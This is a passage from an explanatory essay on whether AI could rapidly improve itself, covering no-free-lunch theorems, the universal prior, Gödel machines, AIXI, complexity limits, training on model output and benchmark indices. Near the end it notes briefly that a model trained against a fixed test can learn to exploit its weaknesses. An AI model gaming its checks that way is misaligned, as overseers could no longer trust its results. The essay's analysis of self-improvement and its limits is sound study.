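A closed set can include or leave out each of the *g* groups, so there are 2ᵍ − 1 non-empty closed sets. There are *N* = *v*ⁿ functions, which give 2ᴺ − 1 non-empty sets of any kind.

In the earlier example with three candidates and two scores, a function can contain zero, one, two or three 1s. These four groups give 15 closed sets out of 255, or about 6 percent. With four candidates, 31 of 65,535 sets are closed, or about one in 2,100. With eight candidates, the fraction is roughly 4 in 10⁷⁵.

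Igel and Toussaint conclude that the theorem almost certainly doesn't apply to a randomly chosen subset of all functions. But there is no reason to think that real problems are a random set. As Igel and Toussaint themselves point out, closed sets could be extremely rare and still be the ones that matter in practice. Even a random set would be little help, because it would contain about half of all possible functions, nearly all of them noise, and all algorithms would perform almost equally well on it.

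Their better argument is that realistic functions don't give neighbouring candidates extremely different scores. Suppose the candidates are oven temperatures and the scores are ratings of a cake from 0 to 10. A change of one degree never turns a perfect cake into an inedible one. Shuffling the ratings could put a 10 next to a 0, so the set of realistic functions isn't closed under shuffling.

This argument uses a fact about the world but rules out only an exact tie. Igel and Toussaint also show that the tie breaks if real problems never have the largest possible number of local minima. A local minimum is a candidate that scores lower than all its neighbours. If each candidate is a setting of ten on-off switches, and neighbours differ in one switch, the largest possible number is 512. If each candidate scores 0 or 1, only two of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions have that many. Leaving out those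 two breaks the tie but would give no algorithm a noticeable advantage. The size of the advantage depends on how likely different problems are.

### A prior that favours short descriptions

The best-known general answer is the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It measures how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a string of a million 1s, which a very short program can print. A record of a million coin tosses would probably need a program about a million bits long, because it has no pattern to exploit. Nearly all strings are like the coin tosses. At most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string.

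The universal prior gives a string *x* a probability roughly proportional to:

2^(−*K*(*x*))

Each extra bit in a string's shortest program halves the string's probability. A 1,000-bit string that a 100-bit program can print is about 2⁹⁰⁰ times as likely as one that needs a 1,000-bit program, whereas a uniform distribution makes them equally likely. We can treat a problem as a string by listing its correct answers in order, so the prior applies to problems too.

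Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) offer a justification for using the universal distribution as a prior in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*. If you run random coin tosses as a computer program, the outputs roughly follow this prior. They assume that some unknown program generates the functions we want to optimise, and argue that it is then more natural to spread probability evenly over programs than over functions. The prior also gives complicated problems a low probability, but never zero.

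### How much a learner gains

Lattimore and Hutter proved that under the universal prior some learning algorithms do better than chance. Suppose an algorithm has seen the correct labels, 0 or 1, for all but a fixed number of a very large set of inputs. If every label so far is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise it predicts the same label for all the rest, whichever of 0 and 1 does better on average. Its average error on the unseen inputs is below 1/2 because "every label is 1" has a short program however many inputs there are, and so keeps a fixed share of the probability. A program for labels that are all 1 until some late exception has to specify where the exception comes, so such exceptions become less likely as the number of inputs grows.

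The result guarantees only that the error is below 1/2, perhaps by a tiny amount, and Lattimore and Hutter call it "extremely weak". They get much more from an algorithm that always picks the simplest rule consistent with the training examples. If those examples are a small random sample from a large and simply described set of inputs, then approximately:

error on unseen inputs ≤ 2*K* / *t*

Here *K* is the complexity of the true rule and *t* is the number of training examples. For a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the error would be at most about 2 percent after 100,000 examples. If the labels are random, *K* is about as large as the number of inputs, and the formula gives no useful limit on the error.

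An AI that learns by picking the simplest explanation also needs a varied sample. Suppose the data are the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. If the AI sees only the first eight, the simplest rule that fits is that the label is always 0, which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. A random half of the sixteen would probably reveal the true rule.

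### Problems that are simple but hard to search

Search is harder, but Everitt and colleagues showed that under the universal prior some search algorithms beat others, as long as the search space is large enough. For example, one function might have its only 1 at the first candidate, and another might have it at an arbitrary candidate far down the list. Both functions have the same collection of scores, so all search algorithms can perform equally well only if the two functions are equally likely. But describing the second function requires giving the position of its 1, which can take about 20 bits when there are a million candidates. The prior therefore makes the first function more likely, so a search does better on average if it starts with the first candidate.

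But they also proved that, for any algorithm, the average number of tries needed to find the best candidate still grows in proportion to the size of the search space. This is because a function that is 1 for a single candidate and 0 for all the others is easy to describe but hard to search. Like a combination lock, it gives no hint until you have the answer. With a million candidates, a typical random function takes about a million bits to describe and a lock takes about 20, so the universal prior gives locks a substantial share of the probability. When every candidate is equally likely to be the lock's answer, no algorithm does better than blind search.

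Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. The number of tries grows in proportion to the number of candidates, but the constant of proportionality may be tiny, perhaps around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for an algorithm with a 100-bit description, so one algorithm could still be far faster than another on any search of realistic size.

The result does show that simplicity alone doesn't make good answers easy to find. That matters for self-improvement, because looking for a better learning algorithm is itself a search. A greatly improved algorithm could have a short description and still take very long to find if almost-right versions worked no better than wrong ones. By contrast, researchers can separately find and test each of the many small innovations that Hanson emphasised. AI research has offered many such partial improvements, but that doesn't guarantee that every important advance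 can be reached through them.

### Which computer, and whether any computer can do it

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. This looks like a serious flaw in the universal prior, because we could design a computer on which a one-bit program prints any string we choose, such as a particular record of a million coin tosses. That record would then count as extremely simple.

The usual reply is that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translator. If the translator is *c* bits long, switching computers makes any description at most *c* bits longer. In prediction, choosing the wrong computer reduces total accuracy by at most about *c* bits, however long the prediction goes on. If *c* is 500, that averages at most about 0.0005 bits per prediction over a million predictions. This resembles the small bet on an unlikely pattern in the coin-flip example,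 where the loss happens only once.

The reply works well only when there is plenty of data. Lattimore and Hutter estimate that the constants in their error formula are around 100 to 500 for a natural choice of computer, far more than the information in the sixteen labels of their own example. They expect the oddities to disappear with more than about 1,000 inputs. Which computer counts as natural is also a judgement, so the universal prior doesn't remove the need for an inductive bias, though it needs a much less specific one than most learning methods do.

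*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) examines what could justify the prior. It proves that an idealised form of Solomonoff's method can do worse than another predictor only to the extent that the other predictor already contains information about the data. This is an impressive guarantee, but a specialised predictor with the right built-in knowledge can still do much better when data are scarce.

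The other problem is that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. To find the shortest program that prints something, we would have to run all the shorter ones, but some of them never stop, and there is no general way to tell which. Any real learner has to use an approximation, such as a standard file compressor, which gives an upper limit on *K*.

This loss is unavoidable. Putnam's argument constructs a sequence that defeats a given learning machine, and the construction requires computing the machine's next guess. Solomonoff's method escapes the argument only because nobody can compute its guesses. Belot adds that, in a technical sense, every computable predictor fails on far more computable sequences than it succeeds on. But this result counts possibilities, as the count of closed sets did, so it is little evidence about which sequences people meet. Putnam's argument is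 little evidence about that either, because its sequence is built to defeat a particular machine.

### Evidence from data and neural networks

We can partly measure whether real problems are simple in this sense. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) compressed ordinary data sets. A collection of Amazon reviews shrank to 393 megabytes, including the program needed to restore it. If its contents had come from a uniform distribution, the chance of compressing it that far would have been less than one in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion. When they shuffled the contents, the compressed size rose to 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the text rather than from a wasteful file format.

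They then tested whether a network built for one kind of data could learn from another. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, turned each row into an image by making every column a pixel, and trained a small image-recognition network on the results. Such networks are designed for data in which neighbouring pixels are related and a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Neither is true of a table, yet the network predicted the labels well.

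To explain this, Goldblum and colleagues used a standard guarantee from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

Here *K* is the number of bits needed to describe the trained network after compression, and *n* is the number of training examples. If *K* is 1,000 and *n* is 100,000, the error on new cases is at most 6 percentage points above the training error, with 99 percent confidence. The guarantee holds whether the world is simple or complicated, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the training cases. But a network with a short description can fit the training data only if the world is simple. In the experiments, this guarantee accounted for most of the network's success on the tables.

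Language models showed a similar bias. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its formula, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3.

It is less clear how much of this preference is built into the networks. Goldblum and colleagues had versions of GPT-2, an earlier model, produce strings of 100 binary digits, and measured each string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that gives the whole string when repeated. Complexity averaged 98.36 for uniformly random strings, about 98.0 for strings from untrained GPT-2 models, and between 46 and 61 for strings from trained ones. With 100,000 strings from each source, the difference between 98.36 and 98.0 is statistically certain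 but tiny. In this test, almost all the preference for simplicity came from training on human text.

Small networks usually do better with few training images and large networks with many. In their last experiment, Goldblum and colleagues mixed the outputs of a small network and a large one, with a penalty for relying on the large one, and learned the mixture from each data set rather than choosing between the networks by hand. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. The two CIFAR collections are much smaller than ImageNet.

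| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (GoogLeNet) | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| Large network (ViT-B/16) | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Mixture | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The mixture nearly matched the better network each time, though it fell about 3 points short on CIFAR-100. So a single procedure can replace one kind of human choice, at least when people have already supplied two good networks to choose from.

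Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should not influence how models are built. They describe several of their experiments as proofs of concept and acknowledge that mathematics cannot establish what real data sets are like in general. Still, the range of data in the experiments makes it hard to believe that real problems have nothing in common.

### Where a preference for simplicity fails

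Later experiments support the general finding but show that networks have their own version of simplicity. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) tested neural networks on rules that give a yes-or-no answer from seven on-off inputs. The networks beat chance when the true rule was simple. Their average error over all possible rules was still 1/2, as the theorem requires, so they did slightly worse than chance on rules that look like noise.

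*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tried all 256 ways of assigning four two-digit codes to four objects: a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle. A network naturally favoured the simpler assignments. But the simplest are of little use, because they give several objects the same code. The useful assignments, which use one digit for colour and the other for shape, are simple but still give each object a different code.

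A bias towards simplicity can also be too strong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work on rules such as parity (whether the number of 1s among certain inputs is odd or even). The researchers found that Transformers are so strongly biased towards simple rules that one can construct noisy data sets from which they fail to learn. Other researchers have designed networks biased towards complex functions instead, so AI researchers can change the bias by changing the design.

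Goldblum and colleagues give a more basic reason why networks fall short of Solomonoff's method. A standard Transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input, so it can't carry out some rules that have short programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) goes further and argues that self-improvement is not near unless AI can also build symbolic models. But a network doesn't need to approximate Solomonoff's method to beat chance on a wide range of real problems, and the gap could equally be one that better algorithms could narrow.

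Physics is one possible reason why neural networks suit the world. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) describes an argument that the problems we care about usually come from physical systems whose energy follows a fairly simple formula with few variables. It also questions whether simplicity in this sense is the same as having a short symbolic description. The argument is plausible for images and sound, but it is harder to see how it would apply to law or poetry, whose link to physics is indirect.

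### Hume's problem

All this evidence comes from problems that people have already met. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume asked what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past. We can't prove by logic that it will, since a world where every pattern stops tomorrow involves no contradiction. We can't show it from experience either, because treating past patterns as evidence about the future assumes that the future will resemble the past.

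Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the no-free-lunch theorems as a version of the first half of Hume's argument. The theorems show that mathematics alone can't prove that one learning algorithm will do better than another. Wolpert applies this to two scientists who favour different algorithms and so reach different hypotheses from the same data. The theorems leave us no reason to prefer either hypothesis before we make some assumption about the world. But they don't supply the second half of Hume's argument, which we would also need to conclude that there is no reason of any kind.

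Wolpert has argued that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the real distribution of problems suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution just as much. They reject averaging over all possible distributions, since someone could ask why those should count equally. They also doubt that it makes sense to say the universe draws problems from a distribution.

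Their own answer is that learning doesn't need one assumption about the whole world. Every inference needs some assumption, but that doesn't mean they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. A doctor can rely on different facts than an astronomer does. This fits their point that many methods can be justified relative to the set of possible rules that the user supplies.

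For example, suppose an AI has written *m* learning algorithms and chooses between them by a simple form of cross-validation, using half of its *n* labelled examples for training and half for testing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the chosen algorithm's expected error is at most √(ln *m* / *n*) above that of the best algorithm in the set. With 1,000 algorithms and 10,000 examples, this limit is 2.6 percentage points. Because the limit grows very slowly with *m*, an AI can test a very large number of algorithms on a modest amount of data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that 20,000 test examples are enough to compare 100 million models, and that the winner's true error will very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error.

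The guarantee is of little use unless at least one of the algorithms is good. It also depends on future problems resembling the test problems, and they may not if an AI redesigns itself to handle new kinds of work.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this doesn't solve Hume's problem. Any justification for the set of possible rules will rest on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own, and so on without end. But this is a problem for all reasoning from experience, including the case against a hard takeoff. People who expect diminishing returns do so because research productivity has fallen in the past, and they too are assuming that a pattern will continue.

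## How far an algorithm can improve before it meets a theoretical limit

If real problems have structure in common and an AI can discover it, its algorithms could get much better at those problems. They could not improve forever, because for any given mix of problems there is a limit to how well an algorithm can do. A hard takeoff from better algorithms therefore depends on how far today's algorithms are from that limit. Researchers know this distance for a few problems, but not for most.

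### The best match to a set of problems

When Wolpert and Macready published their search theorem in 1997, they also gave a formula for performance when some problems are more likely than others. If *P*(*f*) is the probability of meeting the objective function *f*, then the probability that algorithm *A* reaches performance φ after *m* tries is:

*P*(φ | *m*, *A*) = Σ *P*(φ | *f*, *m*, *A*) × *P*(*f*)

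Wolpert describes this sum over all functions as an inner product of two vectors, meaning that you multiply their matching entries and add the results. The first vector describes how the algorithm behaves on each function and the second gives each function's probability, so the algorithm and the world are described separately. Performance depends on how closely the two vectors align.

Average performance works the same way. The table again uses the search for a 1 among three candidates, but now there is a 90 percent chance that the scores never fall from *a* to *b* to *c*. Three functions fit that pattern, with a probability of 30 percent each, and the other four share the remaining 10 percent.

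| Scores of *a*, *b*, *c* | Probability | Tries in order *a*, *b*, *c* | Tries in order *c*, *b*, *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.025 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.025 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.025 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.025 | 1 | 2 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 1.925 | 1.1 |

Both columns of tries still add up to 11, but an algorithm can do well on the likely functions and badly on the unlikely ones. Starting from *c* does this as well as possible, so even an AI that knew the probabilities exactly would need 1.1 tries on average. In this setting, an AI can improve itself only by finding an algorithm that better matches the problems, until no better match exists.

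Benthall uses a similar argument about prediction to conclude that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. A system can get better at predicting by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Accuracy can't exceed that of a perfect calculation, and the hardware limits speed. Benthall treats the starting assumptions as impossible to improve, since any good reason to change them would have to come from data. Only data has no upper bound, and a system has to interact with the world to get more of it.

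This shows that improvement through algorithms alone must stop somewhere, but not where. For example, a program that runs a million times slower than its hardware allows could become a million times faster before reaching its limit.

### Searching for better algorithms

To match its algorithms to real problems, an AI has to find out what those problems are like. Wolpert considers using machine learning for this. You would run several search algorithms on a random sample of real problems, record how well each did, and train a learning algorithm to predict which would do best on new problems. But the same kind of formula applies to the learning algorithm, so it also needs suitable assumptions, as would any algorithm used to choose it.

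*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) argues that the no-free-lunch theorems make it infeasible to search through all possible mind designs, because we have no information that would narrow the search. A blind search would certainly be hopeless, since there are about 10³⁰¹ possible 1,000-bit programs and a useful AI would be far longer.

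But AI researchers can narrow the search, because they start from programs that already work and they know the results of decades of experiments. *From AGI to ASI*, written mainly at Google DeepMind, points out that giving brute-force search more computing power fails on almost everything except toy problems, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. Better inductive biases, rules of thumb and approximate models can rule out most candidates in advance.

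An AI could also become better at the search itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a test for this. An AI and its successor each have to produce an improvement of a given size over whichever AI they are improving. The successor passes if it needs less work or achieves a larger improvement with the same work. Reaching a fixed standard more easily doesn't count, since that could happen even as further progress got harder.

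Sunehag gives the example of a program that looks up binary words in an unordered catalogue. During each search, it splits the entries into groups by their first bit, then by their second, and so on, and keeps all the groups. Later searches can start from a group that an earlier search set aside, so each search takes less work than the one before.

This kind of gain has a limit. If the work consists of whole steps and the first improvement takes *w* steps, the work needed for an equally large improvement can fall at most *w* − 1 times, because each fall saves at least one step and some work always remains. If the work halves each time, a trillion steps shrink to one after about 40 rounds. To keep gaining after that, the AI would have to make larger improvements or get more information about the task. But 40 rounds might be plenty, since doubling efficiency 40 times would multiply it by about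 a trillion.

### Improvement by proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would improve itself without relying on trial and error. It contains its own code and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, environment and goal. While one part works on the current task, another searches for a proof that switching to new code now would serve the goal better than continuing to search. If it finds one, the machine makes the switch. The new code can replace any part of the machine, including the part that searches for proofs.

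Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what one could do. The theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. The machine might therefore have to pass up some helpful changes, however fast its hardware was, because it could never prove that they would help.

Yampolskiy raises another difficulty, from Löb's theorem. A consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. Suppose a machine that acts only on proofs designs a successor that does the same. The machine could conclude that the successor's actions will be good if it could prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But it can't prove this if the successor uses the same axioms.

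The practical obstacles are probably more serious. A machine whose axioms describe its environment incorrectly could prove that a harmful change would help. And to prove that a new training method will improve a chatbot's answers, a machine would need a precise description of what people will ask and what makes an answer good.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) extends this kind of objection to AI systems that don't rely on proofs. It defines general intelligence by how a system performs on a particular distribution of tasks with a particular budget. Rice's theorem shows that no program can correctly decide for every other program whether it behaves in a given way. Majumdar uses a similar argument to show that no procedure can reliably certify general intelligence in every case. A system can't reliably certify itself either, so Majumdar concludes that self-improvement is "ill-posed"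 if it depends on such certificates.

This seems right, but AI research has never depended on them. Researchers test a new model on a sample of tasks and accept a small risk of being wrong, and an AI could do the same. It also doesn't have to judge every possible program, since it can discard any design it can't evaluate.

Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the distribution of tasks can make a system lose its general intelligence. If general intelligence means reaching a pass mark, a system can lose it with only a small drop in performance. A system that succeeds on exactly 95 percent of tasks could miss a 95 percent pass mark if we replaced one task in a thousand with an impossible one, but its success rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

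### AIXI and the limits on any intelligence

The most general limit that theorists have described is AIXI, an ideal agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and uses Solomonoff's prior to give simpler ones a higher probability. It updates these probabilities as it observes the results of its actions. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward in the long run, so it explores only when it expects the information to be useful.

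Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, turned this idea into a measure of intelligence:

intelligence of an agent = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment, and *V*(μ) is the agent's expected reward there. The sum is another inner product of an agent's results and the weights of the problems. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible total, but it isn't the best in every environment. *From AGI to ASI* notes that a more specialised algorithm, such as a large language model, may do better on a particular set of tests.

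AIXI shows that intelligence in this sense has a maximum, but not how close any real system can get to it. No computer can run AIXI. Programs can approximate it, and they improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal gain in intelligence. AIXI's definition also sets no limit on computation, so the maximum for an AI on a fixed stock of chips must be lower.

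*From AGI to ASI* also lists limits that would apply to any superintelligence:

| Source of the limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light. Physical laws also limit the speed of computation and the information that fits into a given space, and they set a minimum energy cost for erasing information. |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately, for example on living things or economies, take as long as the real process does. |
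| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible. |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit prediction and control. |
| Complexity | Some problems take an impractical amount of computation, at least in the worst case. |
| Logic | No program can answer certain questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. |

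We can rarely use these limits to work out whether a superintelligence could achieve something specific, such as curing ageing. Yampolskiy, who reviews many of the same limits, thinks we are probably very far from them. A self-improving program that reached them could still seem superintelligent to us.

### When we know the limit

For some problems, mathematicians have proved how much work any algorithm must do. One example is sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. A simple method goes through the list to find the smallest item, then through the rest to find the next smallest, and so on. For a million items, this takes 999,999 comparisons in the first pass, 999,998 in the second, and about 500 billion altogether.

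Merge sort is much faster. It sorts small groups of items and then merges them into larger groups, comparing only the items at the front of each group. It needs at most about 19 million comparisons to sort a million items, so it is roughly 26,000 times as efficient.

No method that sorts by comparing items can do much better than merge sort. Three items can be in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 different orders. A comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish only four orders, and we need at least three. In general, *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders, and *n* items have *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 of them. Any method must therefore sometimes make at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons, which is about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort is a 26,000-fold improvement on the simple method, but any further improvement could remove less than 3 percent of the remaining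 comparisons.

If an AI redesigned a sorting program that works by comparing items, it could make one enormous improvement and then almost none, however intelligent it became, because any such program needs a proved minimum number of comparisons. Programs that sort in other ways aren't bound by that limit. If the items are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, for example, a program can count how often each number appears and write out the sorted list without comparing any two items. A proved limit may therefore not apply when the problem has extra structure that an algorithm can use.

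### When we don't know the limit

For many other problems, the best known method is still far from the proved minimum. One example is multiplying two tables of numbers, which is one of the main operations in training neural networks. If each table has *n* rows and *n* columns, the usual method takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes roughly *n* to the power of 2.81, and by 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, though the newest methods are faster only for tables too large to occur in practice.

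Any method has to read the 2*n*² numbers in the two tables, but as of 2024 nobody had proved that it must do much more work than that. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, Strassen's method takes about 170 billion multiplications, and there are 200 million numbers to read. The remaining gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to several hundredfold.

Some supposed limits are only conjectures. Yampolskiy argues that if the usual assumptions in complexity theory hold, certain classes of problems will remain only approximately solvable, and better solutions will come from more hardware rather than more intelligence. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a better algorithm can also find better approximations on the same hardware. The assumptions may also be less safe than they seemed. One of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, implies that the time needed to solve a basic type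 of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. *From AGI to ASI* mentions candidate refutations of this hypothesis produced with AI in 2026.

AI research as a whole is more like multiplying tables than like sorting, because no one has proved that training or running a model that can do a scientist's job requires anywhere near the computing power developers use now. So complexity theory gives us no reason to expect AI to stop improving near the human level, although the absence of a known limit isn't evidence that large gains remain.

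### Learning from one's own output

An AI can also learn only so much without new information. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) considers language models that each train on a mixture of real data and text written by their predecessor. Zenil argues that full self-improvement would require the share of real data to fall towards zero, and that the models would then get worse.

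Suppose, for example, that a model has learned from real flips that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. It generates 1,000 flips, and its successor learns only from those. The successor's estimate will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points. If each later generation learns the same way, the typical error grows to about 14 points after 100 generations. Eventually one generation will happen to produce only heads or only tails, and all later generations will do the same. Zenil proves similar results for more general models, showing that their output loses variety and that they drift away from the truth.

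The underlying principle is the data-processing inequality. If *I*(*P*; *Q*ₜ) is the amount of information that version *t* of a model carries about the real world *P*, and the next version learns only from version *t*, then:

*I*(*P*; *Q*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*P*; *Q*ₜ)

The inequality is a theorem that assumes each version learns only from its predecessor, so a system can escape it only by also learning from another source, such as real data. In an idealised case that Zenil also analyses, the gap between the model and the truth shrinks in every round by a fraction α, the share of real data. With 10 percent real data, 22 rounds remove about 90 percent of the gap.

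An AI can also return to the original data. Zenil's more general bound is the information in those data, and a model that hasn't extracted all of it can still improve without new data.

Yampolskiy reports a related result by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney that a program rewriting itself without outside input gains very little information. The first version and the number 1,000,000 are enough to specify the millionth version, and the number adds only about 20 bits. But the amount of information in a program is a poor guide to what it can do. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine what perfect play is, yet working it out would take an astronomical amount of computation. Sunehag calls such results deep because they have short descriptions but take a lot of work to produce. An AI can therefore gain abilities through computation alone, even if it gains almost no information.

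AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, did that. Zenil accepts this example but replies that the rules of chess served as a perfect verifier, which open-ended subjects lack. Zenil argues that a learned judge would deteriorate along with the model, and that a model would learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed test.

Mathematics is a much larger exception than chess. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. If a model gets only one proof in a hundred right, the checker can reject the other 99, and the next model can train entirely on correct proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that about 10,000 AI agents had solved a famous open problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This shows that AI can go well beyond published human knowledge when a computer can check the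 answer, although the result didn't come from a model training on its own output. Sunehag cautions that such a proof might not contain any method that helps with other problems. In this case, researchers used a language model to study the formal proof and build on it, and posted their paper the next day.

An AI that does experiments also has an outside source of information. Even an imperfect test can add information if its result depends on the world. But errors in the test matter most on hard problems. Suppose a test accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 99 percent of the accepted answers are right, but if it is right only 1 percent of the time, that share falls to about half.

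A second test with independent errors would bring the share of right answers back to about 99 percent. Repeating the same test might not help, because a model trained against that test can learn to produce the wrong answers it accepts. For this reason, *From AGI to ASI* describes evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Developers would need tests that work on abilities beyond the human level and keep up with the AI as it improves.

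The paper also discusses what a modern language model could have discovered if trained only on scientific writing from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model could have reasoned its way to general relativity, because it would have lacked concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Even if it had invented them, it would have needed observations to test them. If better AI requires new concepts of this kind, progress will depend on how fast an AI can test them.

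## Whether gains on some tasks carry over to others

A self-improving AI would mostly practise one kind of work, improving AI algorithms. It might become superb at this without getting much better at medicine, diplomacy or running a company. This is the practical form of the no-free-lunch worry. It is weaker than the claim that every gain on some tasks causes losses on others, since it only requires the AI's other abilities to lag behind.

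### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in their model by separating narrow AI capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow capabilities, so AI could get better at AI research at an accelerating rate while the wider economy changed little.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose efficiency doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on. If every doubling raises broad capabilities by 10 percent, they accelerate as well. But if the gains keep halving, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, broad capabilities grow at a steady rate of about 0.8 percent a month. By the end of the second year, efficiency would in theory be infinite, but broad capabilities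 would be only about 21 percent higher than at the start.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. In the second case, the elasticity of broad capabilities to efficiency halves each time efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the rate of this change a "superelasticity", which is −1 here. They think it could be negative in reality if AI can surpass humans at optimising algorithms with the data it has, but lacks the data to surpass them at other practical work.

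Their best guess for AI capabilities in general is a superelasticity near zero, because capabilities have risen by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. But they measure these capabilities with benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), which may not track economic usefulness. Direct economic evidence is thin. They cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Either narrow abilities or slow adoption could explain that result.

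Gains may also fail to spread within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's use by a factor of a thousand lowers the total from 100 units to 50.05, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Some processes also have little room to improve, since code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only get twice as good. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making trained models run faster, and less with designing new networks.

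They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stays slow. It could also spread to other fields. A system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use, and such an algorithm could soon master other kinds of work.

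### One number for many tests

If AI abilities were unrelated, a model's score on one test would tell us little about its score on another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, examined how well a single number can summarise them all. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to compare models, and it rests on this formula:

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_*b* × (*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*))

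*C*_*m* is the model's capability, *D*_*b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_*b* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If α_*b* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent, and a model two units above it scores 88 percent.

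Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then fitted a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they were tested on. The published index rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

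On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single number accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation. It also accounted for 85 percent of the variation in a separate measure, based on how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete. Individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison accounted for a median of 62 percent.

Epoch AI has also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks give the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

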